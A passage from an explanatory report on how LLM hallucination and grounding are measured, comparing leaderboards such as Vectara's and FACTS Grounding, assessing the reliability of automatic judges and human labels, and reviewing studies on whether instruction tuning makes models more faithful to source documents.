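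In November 2025, Vectara published the first results from its new set of 7,731 articles for models to summarize. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that a classifier marks as unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model even smaller than Flash, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, with models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM close behind. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and was outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

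A gap of that size can't be due to chance, because with so many articles the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 points on a rate of 3.3% and 0.8 points on a rate of 13.6%.

Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 15 models at recall, is not the best at grounding on either leaderboard. The two leaderboards can, however, rank other models in opposite orders. GPT-5 is in the leading group on FACTS Grounding, but on Vectara's leaderboard it is more than three times as likely as Flash-Lite to produce a bad summary. On the older FACTS Grounding scores, Flash-Lite had 84.1%, a little below the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while on Vectara's leaderboard it beat every other model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

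Part of the reason is that the tasks differ. Vectara always asks for a summary, so the model can choose which facts to include and leave out confusing passages. A FACTS Grounding prompt usually asks for something specific, such as the outcomes for three kinds of pregnancy complication, and the model has to deal with that part of the document however hard it is. A model that summarizes faithfully may be much less faithful when it has to explain one awkward clause in a contract.

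Length also matters, because Vectara caps summaries at 20% of the article, whereas FACTS Grounding calls for long answers. This alone could explain why scores on the two benchmarks are at different levels. Gemini 3 Pro passed 86.4% of the time on Vectara's benchmark and 69.0% on FACTS Grounding. If each of its claims were equally reliable on both, and errors were independent, its FACTS Grounding answers would need about 2.5 times as many claims as its summaries to produce that difference (ln 0.690 / ln 0.864 ≈ 2.5), which is quite plausible.

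Length is a less convincing explanation for the gap between models on Vectara's leaderboard. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need to contain 4.4 times as many claims as Flash-Lite's for length to explain the whole gap. If Gemini 3 Pro used all 200 words allowed for a 1,000-word article, and both models made the same number of claims per word, Flash-Lite's summary would have to be about 45 words long. Length probably explains some of the gap, but most of it must have another cause. Vectara notes that many of the models with high hallucination rates are reasoning models.

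The two leaderboards also rank models differently because only FACTS Grounding's scoring includes an eligibility check. Small models that write plainly and briefly may therefore rank higher on Vectara's leaderboard than on FACTS Grounding.

Vectara's ranking is more relevant for summarizing news or reports, especially as it also covers long and complex articles, on which most models do worse. FACTS Grounding better matches the work of a system that answers questions about contracts or guidelines. A model that does well on both is a safer choice than the top model on either.

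### A study that counts formatting as faithfulness

Researchers at the University of Hong Kong scored 37 models separately for factuality and faithfulness in *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (HKU Business School, 2025). GPT-5 came first overall, with 72 for factuality and 100 for faithfulness in its thinking mode. The 37 models averaged 46 for factuality and 78 for faithfulness.

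The two qualities go together more in this study than on FACTS. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.63, compared with 0.33 between grounding and recall in the December table. But the study defines faithfulness much more broadly. A model loses points for contradicting the supplied text, and also for omitting a requirement or getting the format wrong, so the score mixes grounding with instruction following. The higher correlation therefore doesn't necessarily count against the idea that knowledge and grounding are only loosely related.

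Seven models appear both in this study and in the December table:

| Model | Hong Kong faithfulness score | FACTS Grounding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 69.6 |
| o3 | 100 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 96 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 | 69.9 |
| Grok 4 | 80 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 45.6 |

OpenAI's o3 has a perfect score on one test and fails almost two-thirds of the prompts on the other, probably because it follows instructions about content and layout very well but adds claims that the document doesn't support. Harrowby answer B might pass a test that checks mainly for contradictions and broken instructions, because its comparison to a standard marathon is true, nothing in it contradicts the notice, and it keeps to the three-sentence limit.

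The Hong Kong scores are also coarse. Every faithfulness score is a multiple of 4, as it would be if the test had 25 items. In that case, a score of 80 would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and the scores would not distinguish most of the models in the middle of the ranking.

HKU Business School concludes that reasoning models are better at avoiding hallucinations, counting both kinds together. But the faithfulness scores don't show this for the models it tested with and without thinking. Claude 4 Opus, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Grok 3 scored 4 to 8 points lower with thinking on, and Qwen 3 scored the same. Differences that small could be chance, so the study is weak evidence on whether thinking helps or hurts faithfulness.

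### When models find their own sources

All of these tests give the model the source text. In many products, however, the model searches the web itself and cites pages in its answer, and a reader may assume that the cited page supports the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested how often it does not.

The researchers wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One asks whether a witness may testify that, the night before an assault, the defendant said he planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. After each answer, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

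For the three subjects other than programming, the judge splits the answers into single claims. For each claim, it checks whether the cited source exists and, if so, reads the full text, including PDFs, to see whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. In one example, a model writes that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the right paper. That paper requires answers that do not change over time, but a reader who doesn't open it has no reason to doubt the claim.

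For programming, where citations are rare, the judge checks the whole answer for packages and functions that don't exist.

The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail verification, averaged over the four subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, about 30% with web search and 60% without it. GPT-5.2 with thinking and search was also at about 30%. These 30% figures include invented references and programming errors as well as citations of real pages that don't support the claim. Fan and colleagues report that this last kind of error remained common even with search.

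An error rate of 30% per claim is far worse than 30% per answer. The ten answers that Fan and colleagues gave to human annotators contained about 12 claims each. If each claim had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, only 0.7¹² ≈ 1.4% of such answers would be free of errors. On FACTS Grounding, where one bad claim fails an answer, Claude 4.5 Opus passed 62% of the time.

The subject matter explains much of the difference. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose niche material, and half of their research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations. Results for models with search look much better on easier questions. When Cheng and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Opus a search engine and questions with one short answer, it was right on 88% of those it attempted. But they checked only the final answer, and a model can answer correctly while citing a page that doesn't contain the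 answer.

The judge is reasonably reliable on this material. It agreed with the annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether the reference was right and 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. The comparison covers only about 120 claims, all from research questions, so it is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable on law and medicine.

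More capable models did consistently better on HalluHard, unlike on Vectara's leaderboard. According to the HalluHard website, hallucination rates fell from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini to GPT-5, and the newest flagship models did best. Stored knowledge and search skill help a model work out which case or guideline is relevant, but they help little when someone has already supplied the right document. Fan and colleagues add that tests with supplied documents partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use only those documents.

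Long conversations made the problem worse for questions that needed citations. Models built on their own earlier mistakes, and 3% to 20% of incorrect references reappeared in later answers. A lawyer who asks follow-up questions should therefore check the citations in the first answer before relying on later ones. In programming, the error rate fell as the conversation went on because the questions became narrower.

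## How far the automatic judges can be trusted

Every FACTS Grounding score comes from judge models whose verdicts often differ from people's, so a score of 70% does not mean that 70% of a model's answers are grounded.

### How researchers check a judge

Researchers check an automatic judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same answers. Cheng and colleagues did this with 320 answers for version 2 of FACTS Grounding. They published percentages rather than counts, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers only if people labelled 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded.

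| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers it passed | 183 of 252 | 210 of 252 |
| Ungrounded answers it passed | 22 of 68 | 35 of 68 |
| Recall | 73% | 83% |
| False-positive rate | 32% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 76% |
| Macro-F1 | 65% | 65% |

For a judge, *recall* is the share of grounded answers that it passes. (This is unrelated to the tests of recall from memory in the previous section.) The *false-positive rate* is the share of ungrounded answers that it passes. GPT-5 is the stricter of the two judges, but it fails more than a quarter of the grounded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passes about half of the ungrounded answers.

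Both judges are less accurate than a judge that passes everything, which would be right on 252 of the 320 answers, or 79%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when most answers are grounded, and Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by *macro-F1* instead. This gives equal weight to the two labels, grounded and ungrounded. For each label,

F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

where c is the number of answers to which the judge correctly gave that label, and e is the total number of answers it got wrong. GPT-5 made 91 errors. Its F1 is 366/457 ≈ 0.80 for grounded answers and 92/183 ≈ 0.50 for ungrounded ones, and the average is 0.65. A judge that passed everything would score 0.88 and 0, for an average of 0.44.

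The low F1 for ungrounded answers matters to anyone who uses such a judge to screen individual answers. GPT-5 judged 115 of the 320 answers ungrounded, but people had labelled 69 of those 115 as grounded.

### What judge errors do to a score

A judge passes some answers correctly and others by mistake. If the true rate is the share of a model's answers that are grounded, then

observed score = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

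*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on using an imperfect test to estimate how common something is.

The two FACTS judges have an average recall of 78% and an average false-positive rate of 42%. Leaving aside the eligibility check, the formula becomes

observed score ≈ 42 + 0.36 × true rate

with both rates in per cent. A perfectly grounded model would score about 78, and a model that never gave a grounded answer would score about 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2 is therefore close to the maximum. The formula also shrinks differences, so that two models whose true rates are 10 points apart would differ by only 3.6 points on the leaderboard.

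The version 1 judges left an even smaller gap between the scores of grounded and ungrounded models. On the same 320 answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49 and GPT-4o passed 48. With those judges, a perfectly grounded model would score about 89 and a wholly ungrounded one about 76.

This accounts for the drop in Google's scores between the versions. If 90% of a model's answers were grounded, the formula predicts a score of 87.4 with the old judges and 74.4 with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 (as a preview release) and 74.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits almost as well. Its version 2 score implies that 78% of its answers were grounded, which predicts a version 1 score of 85.8, and it scored 85.3.

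### Why one correction does not fit every model

It is tempting to correct the whole leaderboard by solving for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does:

true rate = (observed score − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This gives a plausible 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2 and 29.3, below the supposed minimum of 42, so their corrected rates are −16% and −35%.

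Chance might explain why o3's result is below the minimum of 42, since that minimum comes from only 68 ungrounded answers and has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 12 points. But o4-mini's result is slightly too far below the minimum for chance to explain it. Even with a lower minimum, the formula would imply that almost none of o3's answers were grounded, which is hard to believe.

Disqualified answers could also explain the gap, because they score zero even if they are grounded. If none of o4-mini's answers were grounded, the eligibility check would have to remove 30% of them to lower its score from 42 to 29.3. If half were grounded, it would have to remove about 51%. In version 1, no model lost more than 2.9 points this way.

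The version 1 check for ineligible answers was also weak. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 answers, of which 150 appear to have been ineligible. GPT-4o caught only 29 of those, and all three judges had to agree to disqualify an answer. The version 2 judges may be stricter, so disqualification is still a possible explanation, but only if it is far more common than it was in version 1.

The more likely explanation is that the judges' error rates depend on whose answers they are reading. Length alone could cause this. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of supported sentences and misses half of the unsupported ones:

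| Length of answer | Passes if fully grounded | Passes with one unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% | 0.5 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 38% |
| 30 sentences | 0.97³⁰ ≈ 40% | 0.5 × 0.97²⁹ ≈ 21% |

Under these assumptions, a perfectly grounded model that wrote 30 sentences per answer would score about 40. Real judges may well make this many errors. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the most accurate judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, though that figure includes both kinds of error.

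The FACTS judges' error rates varied with the answers they judged. On the roughly 400 answers that Jacovi and colleagues used to choose their judge prompts, GPT-4o passed 32% of the ungrounded answers as grounded. On Cheng and colleagues' 320 answers, with what appears to be the same prompt, it passed 71% of the ungrounded ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from 56% to 85%. The reason may be that newer models make subtler mistakes, which older judges miss.

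Another possible reason is that judges look better on the answers used to choose their prompts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 labelled examples to tune a prompt for judging faithfulness with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's agreement with people was 0.56 on those examples and 0.35 on 108 new ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With Kimi as the judge, agreement was 0.71 on both sets. A judge's accuracy should therefore be measured on answers that were not used to set it up.

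*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the same judges on answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It measured judge quality as recall minus false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, and is also the denominator of the correction. On maths questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's, so using one correction for both models was reasonable. On biology questions it scored 0.18 and 0.53, and using one correction for both ranked the wrong model higher, with misleadingly high confidence.

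The correction magnifies this kind of problem because it divides by judge quality, which is 0.36 for the two FACTS judges together. If the judges passed one model's answers 5 points less often for a reason unrelated to grounding, such as length, the corrected gap would be wrong by 5 / 0.36 ≈ 14 points.

Reusing a correction for a new version of the same system is also risky. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared successive versions of coding agents, whose work can be checked by running tests. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed work from more capable agents. Both studies concern tasks other than grounding, but they give good reason to measure a judge's error rates separately on each model's answers.

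### Do judges favour their own answers?

Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers a mean of 3.23% higher than other models' answers. They used three judges from different companies because the judges were also among the models being ranked. If the 3.23% is in percentage points, this bias adds about 1.1 points to a model's average when it is one of three judges, and 1.6 when it is one of two. That is small, but more than the gaps between Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the December table.

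In the rankings before disqualification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on the public prompts when it was the judge, but fourth with either of the other two judges. On the private prompts, it ranked itself fourth. A ranking from one set of prompts can therefore suggest favouritism that a second set does not confirm.

Scores depended much more on the choice of judge than on favouritism. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 85.8% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, while GPT-4o passed 67.2% of them. All three judges still ranked OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview as the bottom two.

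A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are better. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) dealt with this in *Eval-Pair Matrix* by having GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all judge the same answers. They took 275 questions from GaRAGe and changed one fact in the passages. For example, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games to 35%. The models answered from the altered passages and then judged all the answers against the original passages without being told about the change.

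When an answer came from a judge's own model, that judge was 0.5 points less likely to catch the planted error than the other two judges were, a difference well within chance. Favouritism may be weaker here because the judge is checking a specific claim rather than judging style.

The judges caught about 85% of the planted errors when an answer simply repeated them. In the FACTS validation, GPT-5 caught 68% of the ungrounded answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49%. A swapped number is probably easier to find than a dropped "most" or a slightly overstated conclusion, so a judge that does well on planted errors may still miss many natural ones.

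### Hard cases

*FaithBench* shows how badly judges can do on difficult answers. Bao and colleagues had people mark the doubtful passages in its summaries with one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** the article contradicts the claim, or the claim is unsupported and not acceptable on other grounds.
- **Benign:** the claim isn't in the article, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept it.
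- **Questionable:** people may reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

Bao and colleagues counted benign summaries as acceptable and questionable ones as hallucinated. They scored each detector by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of acceptable summaries it passes and the share of hallucinated ones it catches. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector, which splits a summary into claims and checks them with GPT-4o, reached 62%. GPT-4o with a FACTS Grounding prompt reached 52%. Most detectors failed mainly by missing unwanted hallucinations.

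These figures are biased against detectors such as GPT-4o, because the summaries were selected partly on the basis of those detectors' disagreements. On the more ordinary answers in the FACTS validation, GPT-5 reaches a balanced accuracy of 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches 66%.

FaithJudge does much better with its human notes. Tamber and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on *FaithBench*, against 68.8% for the best earlier method. Both figures exclude the benign and questionable summaries, so the right baseline for comparison is 68.8%, not 62%.

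FaithJudge passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries and 74 of 396 unwanted ones. The earlier formula would give a perfect model a score of 87 and a wholly ungrounded one 19, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as almost 7 points, compared with 3.6 on FACTS Grounding. FaithJudge still underestimates hallucinations, most visibly for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, which would make those models look better than they are.

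Ten models form 45 pairs. FaithJudge ordered 6 of those pairs differently from the human labels, while Vectara's older leaderboard ordered 16 differently. The leaderboard's figure depends on how the comparison is made, because the leaderboard ranks that Bao and colleagues printed reverse only 5 pairs when compared with the same paper's count of all hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues combined the annotators' labels differently, which may partly explain the difference.

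FaithJudge was less accurate with a majority vote of four models, including o3-mini (80.2%), than with o3-mini alone (84.0%). Using judges from several companies can reduce favouritism, but weak judges can still outvote a good one.

### People disagree too

All of these accuracy figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between *FaithBench* annotators was 0.75 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.68 when benign was a separate label and to 0.58 when questionable was. These scores were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before the discussion, agreement on some batches was as low as 0.

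People also find long documents hard. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labelled sentences using a definition close to FACTS Grounding's. After two rounds of training, they were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. The FACTS judges agreed with human labels 72% and 76% of the time on a different set of answers, so they may be closer in accuracy to a single trained annotator than their error rates suggest.

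Even a few wrong labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 280 of 320 answers are truly grounded and 40 are not, and people mislabel 10% of each group. They will label 64 answers ungrounded, 36 correctly and 28 by mistake. A perfect judge would pass those 28, so its false-positive rate would appear to be 28/64, or 44%, and its recall would appear to be 98%. Wrong labels may therefore account for some of the FACTS judges' 42% false-positive rate, although they wouldn't explain why the judges' recall is only 78%.

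*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked labels in two older collections of news summaries. In 84 cases, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original label. When both models found a hallucination that the label had missed, two human reviewers sided with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both models found no hallucination but the label reported one, the reviewers sided with the models in 27 of 40 cases.

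This is good evidence that the original annotators missed errors, but it probably overstates how often the models were right. The reviewers were authors of the paper, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding. A plausible explanation can persuade a reader to reject a summary they would otherwise have accepted. Even so, the two reviewers initially agreed on only 83% to 88% of the disputed cases.

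A judge can also appear better or worse depending on whose labels it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with another on 90% to 95%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. The two annotators labelled different claims, so part of the difference in agreement may come from the claims rather than the annotators.

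Automatic judges make some errors that disagreement among people doesn't explain. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a judge with two people on 741 facts related to meeting summaries. The judge agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other on whether a summary was complete, but less well on whether it was faithful.

Some apparent errors by judges arise because the judges and the human labelers apply different definitions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) used human labels of factual correctness for 900 short answers. Judges told to look for support in a reference answer flagged many correct answers for including true details that the reference lacked. Asking the judges about factual correctness instead brought their verdicts closer to the human labels for most combinations of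 judge and answering model. When a model has been told to answer only from a source, a judge asked whether the answer is correct may make the opposite mistake and accept true facts that the source doesn't contain.

### What a gap of 2, 10 or 30 points means

A 2-point gap on a leaderboard like FACTS Grounding is too small to justify preferring one model over the other. It is within the margin of sampling error, and bias towards one model in one of two judges could produce most of it.

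A 10-point gap between two models is usually too large to be chance, and if the judges treated both models alike, the true gap would be about 28 points. But the judges may have treated them differently. One of Li's judges reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalised a habit that had no effect on the official result. It is still reasonable to expect the higher-scoring model to be better grounded, especially if both write answers of similar length and a judge from another company ranks them the same way. If one writes much longer answers, the order is uncertain.

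If two models score 30 points apart, the higher-scoring one is very probably better grounded on that kind of task. Judge error could explain the whole gap only if the judges passed equally good answers from the other model 30 points less often. The example with 10 and 30 sentences shows that this is possible, so it is still worth comparing answer lengths and reading some of the failed answers. The true size of the gap remains unknown. The correction would turn 30 points into 83, which is no more believable than o3's −16%.

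## Does better instruction following make a model more faithful?

Researchers use "instruction following" for two different abilities, and whether a model that is better at it is also more faithful depends on which one they mean. Better instruction following ought to make a model more faithful when the model is instructed to answer only from given sources.

### Being helpful and obeying limits

Some researchers use "instruction following" to mean helpfulness, or how well and fully a model answers an open-ended request. They usually measure this by asking a strong model to rate the answers. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 on qualities that included depth, creativity and level of detail.

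Others use "instruction following" to mean obeying explicit limits, such as "no more than three sentences". The best-known test of this is IFEval. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as having about 540 prompts with 25 types of limit, including length, capital letters and file format. A program checks whether each answer obeys the limits. IFBench, a newer and harder test, works the same way with 58 types.

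The two abilities respond differently to training. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for selecting the best examples from a large training set. Training on the selected examples improved the quality of models' answers, but IFEval scores were highest when the model trained on the full set.

Helpfulness can conflict with an instruction to use only the given source. A visitor who asks what the Harrowby Marathon costs would probably also like to know what similar races charge, and a judge that rewards detail would rate an answer with that information higher. Better instruction following, by contrast, should help a model stick to its source, since "use only the notice" is a constraint like any other.

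Tests like IFEval leave out the instruction to answer only from given sources, because a program can count sentences but can't check whether a claim comes from a document. The instruction also asks the model to suppress something it normally does well, answering from what it knows. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) distinguishes doing a task well from overriding a familiar task when told to, and cites earlier work in which models picked an option from a multiple-choice question even though none was right. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that conflict with habits from training, which it describes as a gap in earlier benchmarks.

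### Training for helpfulness made an early model less faithful

To test the conflict, Wu and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, to answer questions from passages and summarise news articles. They then trained it on about 257,000 general instructions with good answers, leaving out examples that came with a document. Before and after this second round of training, they gave it 300 open requests and 1,000 items from each of six tasks with documents. Every document task included the instruction "Do not include new information beyond the given passages."

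On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's helpfulness score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, while its faithfulness on tasks with free-form answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness fell only slightly on tasks where the answer had to be a phrase copied from a passage, probably because copying leaves little room for additions.

In one of their tests, the model had to summarise directions for drawing a spider's web. Before the general training, it wrote two short sentences taken from the directions. Afterwards, it called the text a simple tutorial and added a claim that appears nowhere in the directions: "It is a great way to practice your drawing skills."

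Longer answers explain only part of the fall in faithfulness. Answers in the general training data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries, so Wu and colleagues looked separately at answers no longer than the reference answer and at those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness dropped substantially in both groups, and more among the longer answers.

The way they measured faithfulness is a bigger worry. For free-form answers, they used a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another. It compares each sentence of the answer with each sentence of the source and keeps the best match. "The race is in May and runners must be adults" follows from the Harrowby notice, but the classifier would probably score it low because it combines two sentences of the notice, and neither implies it alone. A model trained on chatty answers may well rephrase and combine more,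 so some of the fall from 0.82 to 0.55 could reflect style. The figures are also average classifier scores, so 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were grounded.

Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They trained Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, on the document tasks. It became more faithful, but its helpfulness score fell by 37.9%. The score fell by 36.8% on a sample of simpler requests and by 22.0% among answers of similar length before and after training, so shorter answers explain perhaps two-fifths of the overall drop.

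When asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, the original Vicuna wrote about a fluffy creature waddling after its mother, while the retrained model called it "a young duck that has not yet developed its full adult plumage". Both sentences follow the instruction, but a judge that rewards creativity and detail will rate the first higher. Part of what Vicuna lost in retraining was therefore vivid description rather than the ability to follow instructions.

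The untrained Vicuna also shows how much the two abilities can differ within one model. Its helpfulness score of 0.79 was the highest in the study, which made it the best instruction follower of the group by the usual measure of the time. Yet when the prompt told it to answer by extracting a phrase from the passages, its answer matched a phrase in them only 10% of the time.

### The trade-off mostly came from training in sequence

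Wu and colleagues then looked for a way to keep both abilities. Simply mixing the two kinds of training data recovered most of the loss. Their own method, RESET, improves on the mixture by having the model produce its own training examples:

1. Train the model on the mixture.
2. Have it answer a sample of the training prompts several times, with different amounts of randomness.
3. Score every answer. For a prompt with documents, the score is s_task + 2 × s_faith, where s_task measures closeness to the reference answer and s_faith measures faithfulness. For an open request, a helpfulness score takes the place of s_faith.
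4. Keep the best answer to each prompt and train the model briefly on those.

The standard version uses 8,000 selected answers. A stricter version samples twice as many candidates and keeps only 2,000.

| Training given to Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, free-form tasks | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds mixed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both kinds mixed, then strict RESET | 0.92 | 0.77 |

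Training for both goals together lowered faithfulness by 0.02 and helpfulness by 0.04 compared with the best score on each. Strict RESET then raised faithfulness well above what training on documents alone had achieved. On news summaries, faithfulness rose from 0.67 to 0.88, a gain of 31%. The two goals hardly conflict when a model trains for both together, though they do when it trains for one and then the other.

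The size of RESET's gain is less certain than its direction. Wu and colleagues used the same classifier to pick the model's training answers and to score the final model, so the model may partly have learned to write sentences that the classifier scores highly. The model also did well on document collections it had not seen in training, but they scored those answers with the same classifier. They acknowledge this risk, and that they tested only one small family of models.

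### Instruction data with and without documents

If general instruction data weakens grounding because it contains no documents, adding documents should help. To test this, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both versions used the same 29,000 instructions, but only one had relevant passages attached.

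When both versions had passages at test time, the one trained with passages scored an average of 5.5 percentage points higher across 11 sets of questions. The gain was 8.6 points on two sets with altered or especially complicated passages, but Llama 2 got about 10 points worse on one set. These scores measure only correct answers, so they don't show whether the models stopped adding unsupported claims.

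Lee and colleagues also measured the models' *attention*, the weight a model gives to different parts of the preceding text as it writes each word. The version trained with passages gave most weight to the passage for 61% of the words it wrote, compared with 24% for the other version. However, it was worse than the other version at answering from memory without a passage. Training a single model on an even mixture of examples with and without passages gave the best balance between using a passage and answering from memory.

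*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training with more context made them more accurate when the context supported the right answer, and less accurate when the context was missing or misleading. Under a source-only instruction, however, a model should follow the document even if it is misleading.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few answers in three common training sets depended on text supplied by the user. Models trained on such data learned to give the user's text less weight. Adding a marker during training to the examples that did depend on the user's text made models better at using supplied text later.

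Even training on examples that include documents can make a model less faithful to the documents it is given. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models repeatedly during instruction training, using passages that contradicted well-known facts. Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer about 30% of the time at first, rose to 60% early in training, then fell back to around 35%. Over the same period, its scores on standard tests kept rising, including on a test of answering questions from passages.

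Their explanation turns on two kinds of training example. One has a passage stating that Emmy loved playing the violin, and asks what instrument Emmy played. The model has never heard of Emmy, so it must read the passage. The other is the same except that it is about Einstein, and a model that remembers Einstein's violin can answer without reading. If a share p of the examples are like Emmy's, the total error that training tries to reduce is

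L = p × L_Emmy + (1 − p) × L_Einstein

At first the Emmy examples have the larger errors, so they cause most of the changes to the model, and it learns to answer from the passage. Once it answers those well, most of the remaining error comes from the Einstein examples. The model can reduce that error by relying more on its memory, and it comes to rely less on the passage.

This also explains why scores rise on ordinary tests, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree. When Goyal and colleagues removed the training examples that had no passage, the decline still happened, as their explanation predicts. They observed it in three models of about 7 billion parameters as the models were trained to imitate example answers. These results don't show whether the decline persists through the later training stages that companies now use, which reward a model for its own answers.

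### Training a model to prefer the source

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models for faithfulness directly, with pairs of answers to the same question. They built the pairs from chains of facts. One chain is that the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III. They changed each link, so that Moore became American and Željko Komšić became the American president, and edited a passage to match. The question asks who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The pair consists of:

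- a faithful answer, which reasons through the altered facts to Željko Komšić;
- a stubborn answer, which reasons through the real ones to Charles III.

They trained the models with a standard method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). If P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, the loss for one pair is

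loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(P(faithful) / P₀(faithful)) − ln(P(stubborn) / P₀(stubborn)) ] )

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start P equals P₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the ratio P/P₀ for the faithful answer relative to the same ratio for the stubborn one.

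On questions that needed one altered fact, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer 24% of the time before training and 74% afterwards. Llama 2 7B went from 62% to 92%. Training only on the faithful answers, with no unfaithful ones for comparison, raised Qwen2-7B to just 25%. A model apparently learns much more from seeing the faithful answer next to an unfaithful one.

Bi and colleagues also report better instruction following. They put changed facts into the prompt as instructions, then asked questions that depended on the changes. With five worked examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 58% to 82% and Llama 3 8B's from 68% to 83%. This is encouraging because the changes came from the user rather than a retrieved passage. But the test is close to what the models had trained on, so it gives little evidence of whether they would write better recipes or keep to three sentences.

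Bi and colleagues have even weaker evidence that the training leaves other abilities intact. It comes from one multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, on which average scores changed by no more than about a point. This does show that the models had not started to treat false claims, such as Moore being American, as true. But the study did not measure helpfulness, which Wu and colleagues found had suffered.

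The training pairs also never reward a model for declining to answer, because every altered passage contains an answer. A model could learn from them to use the answer in the passage, yet still invent an entry fee when the notice doesn't list one.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

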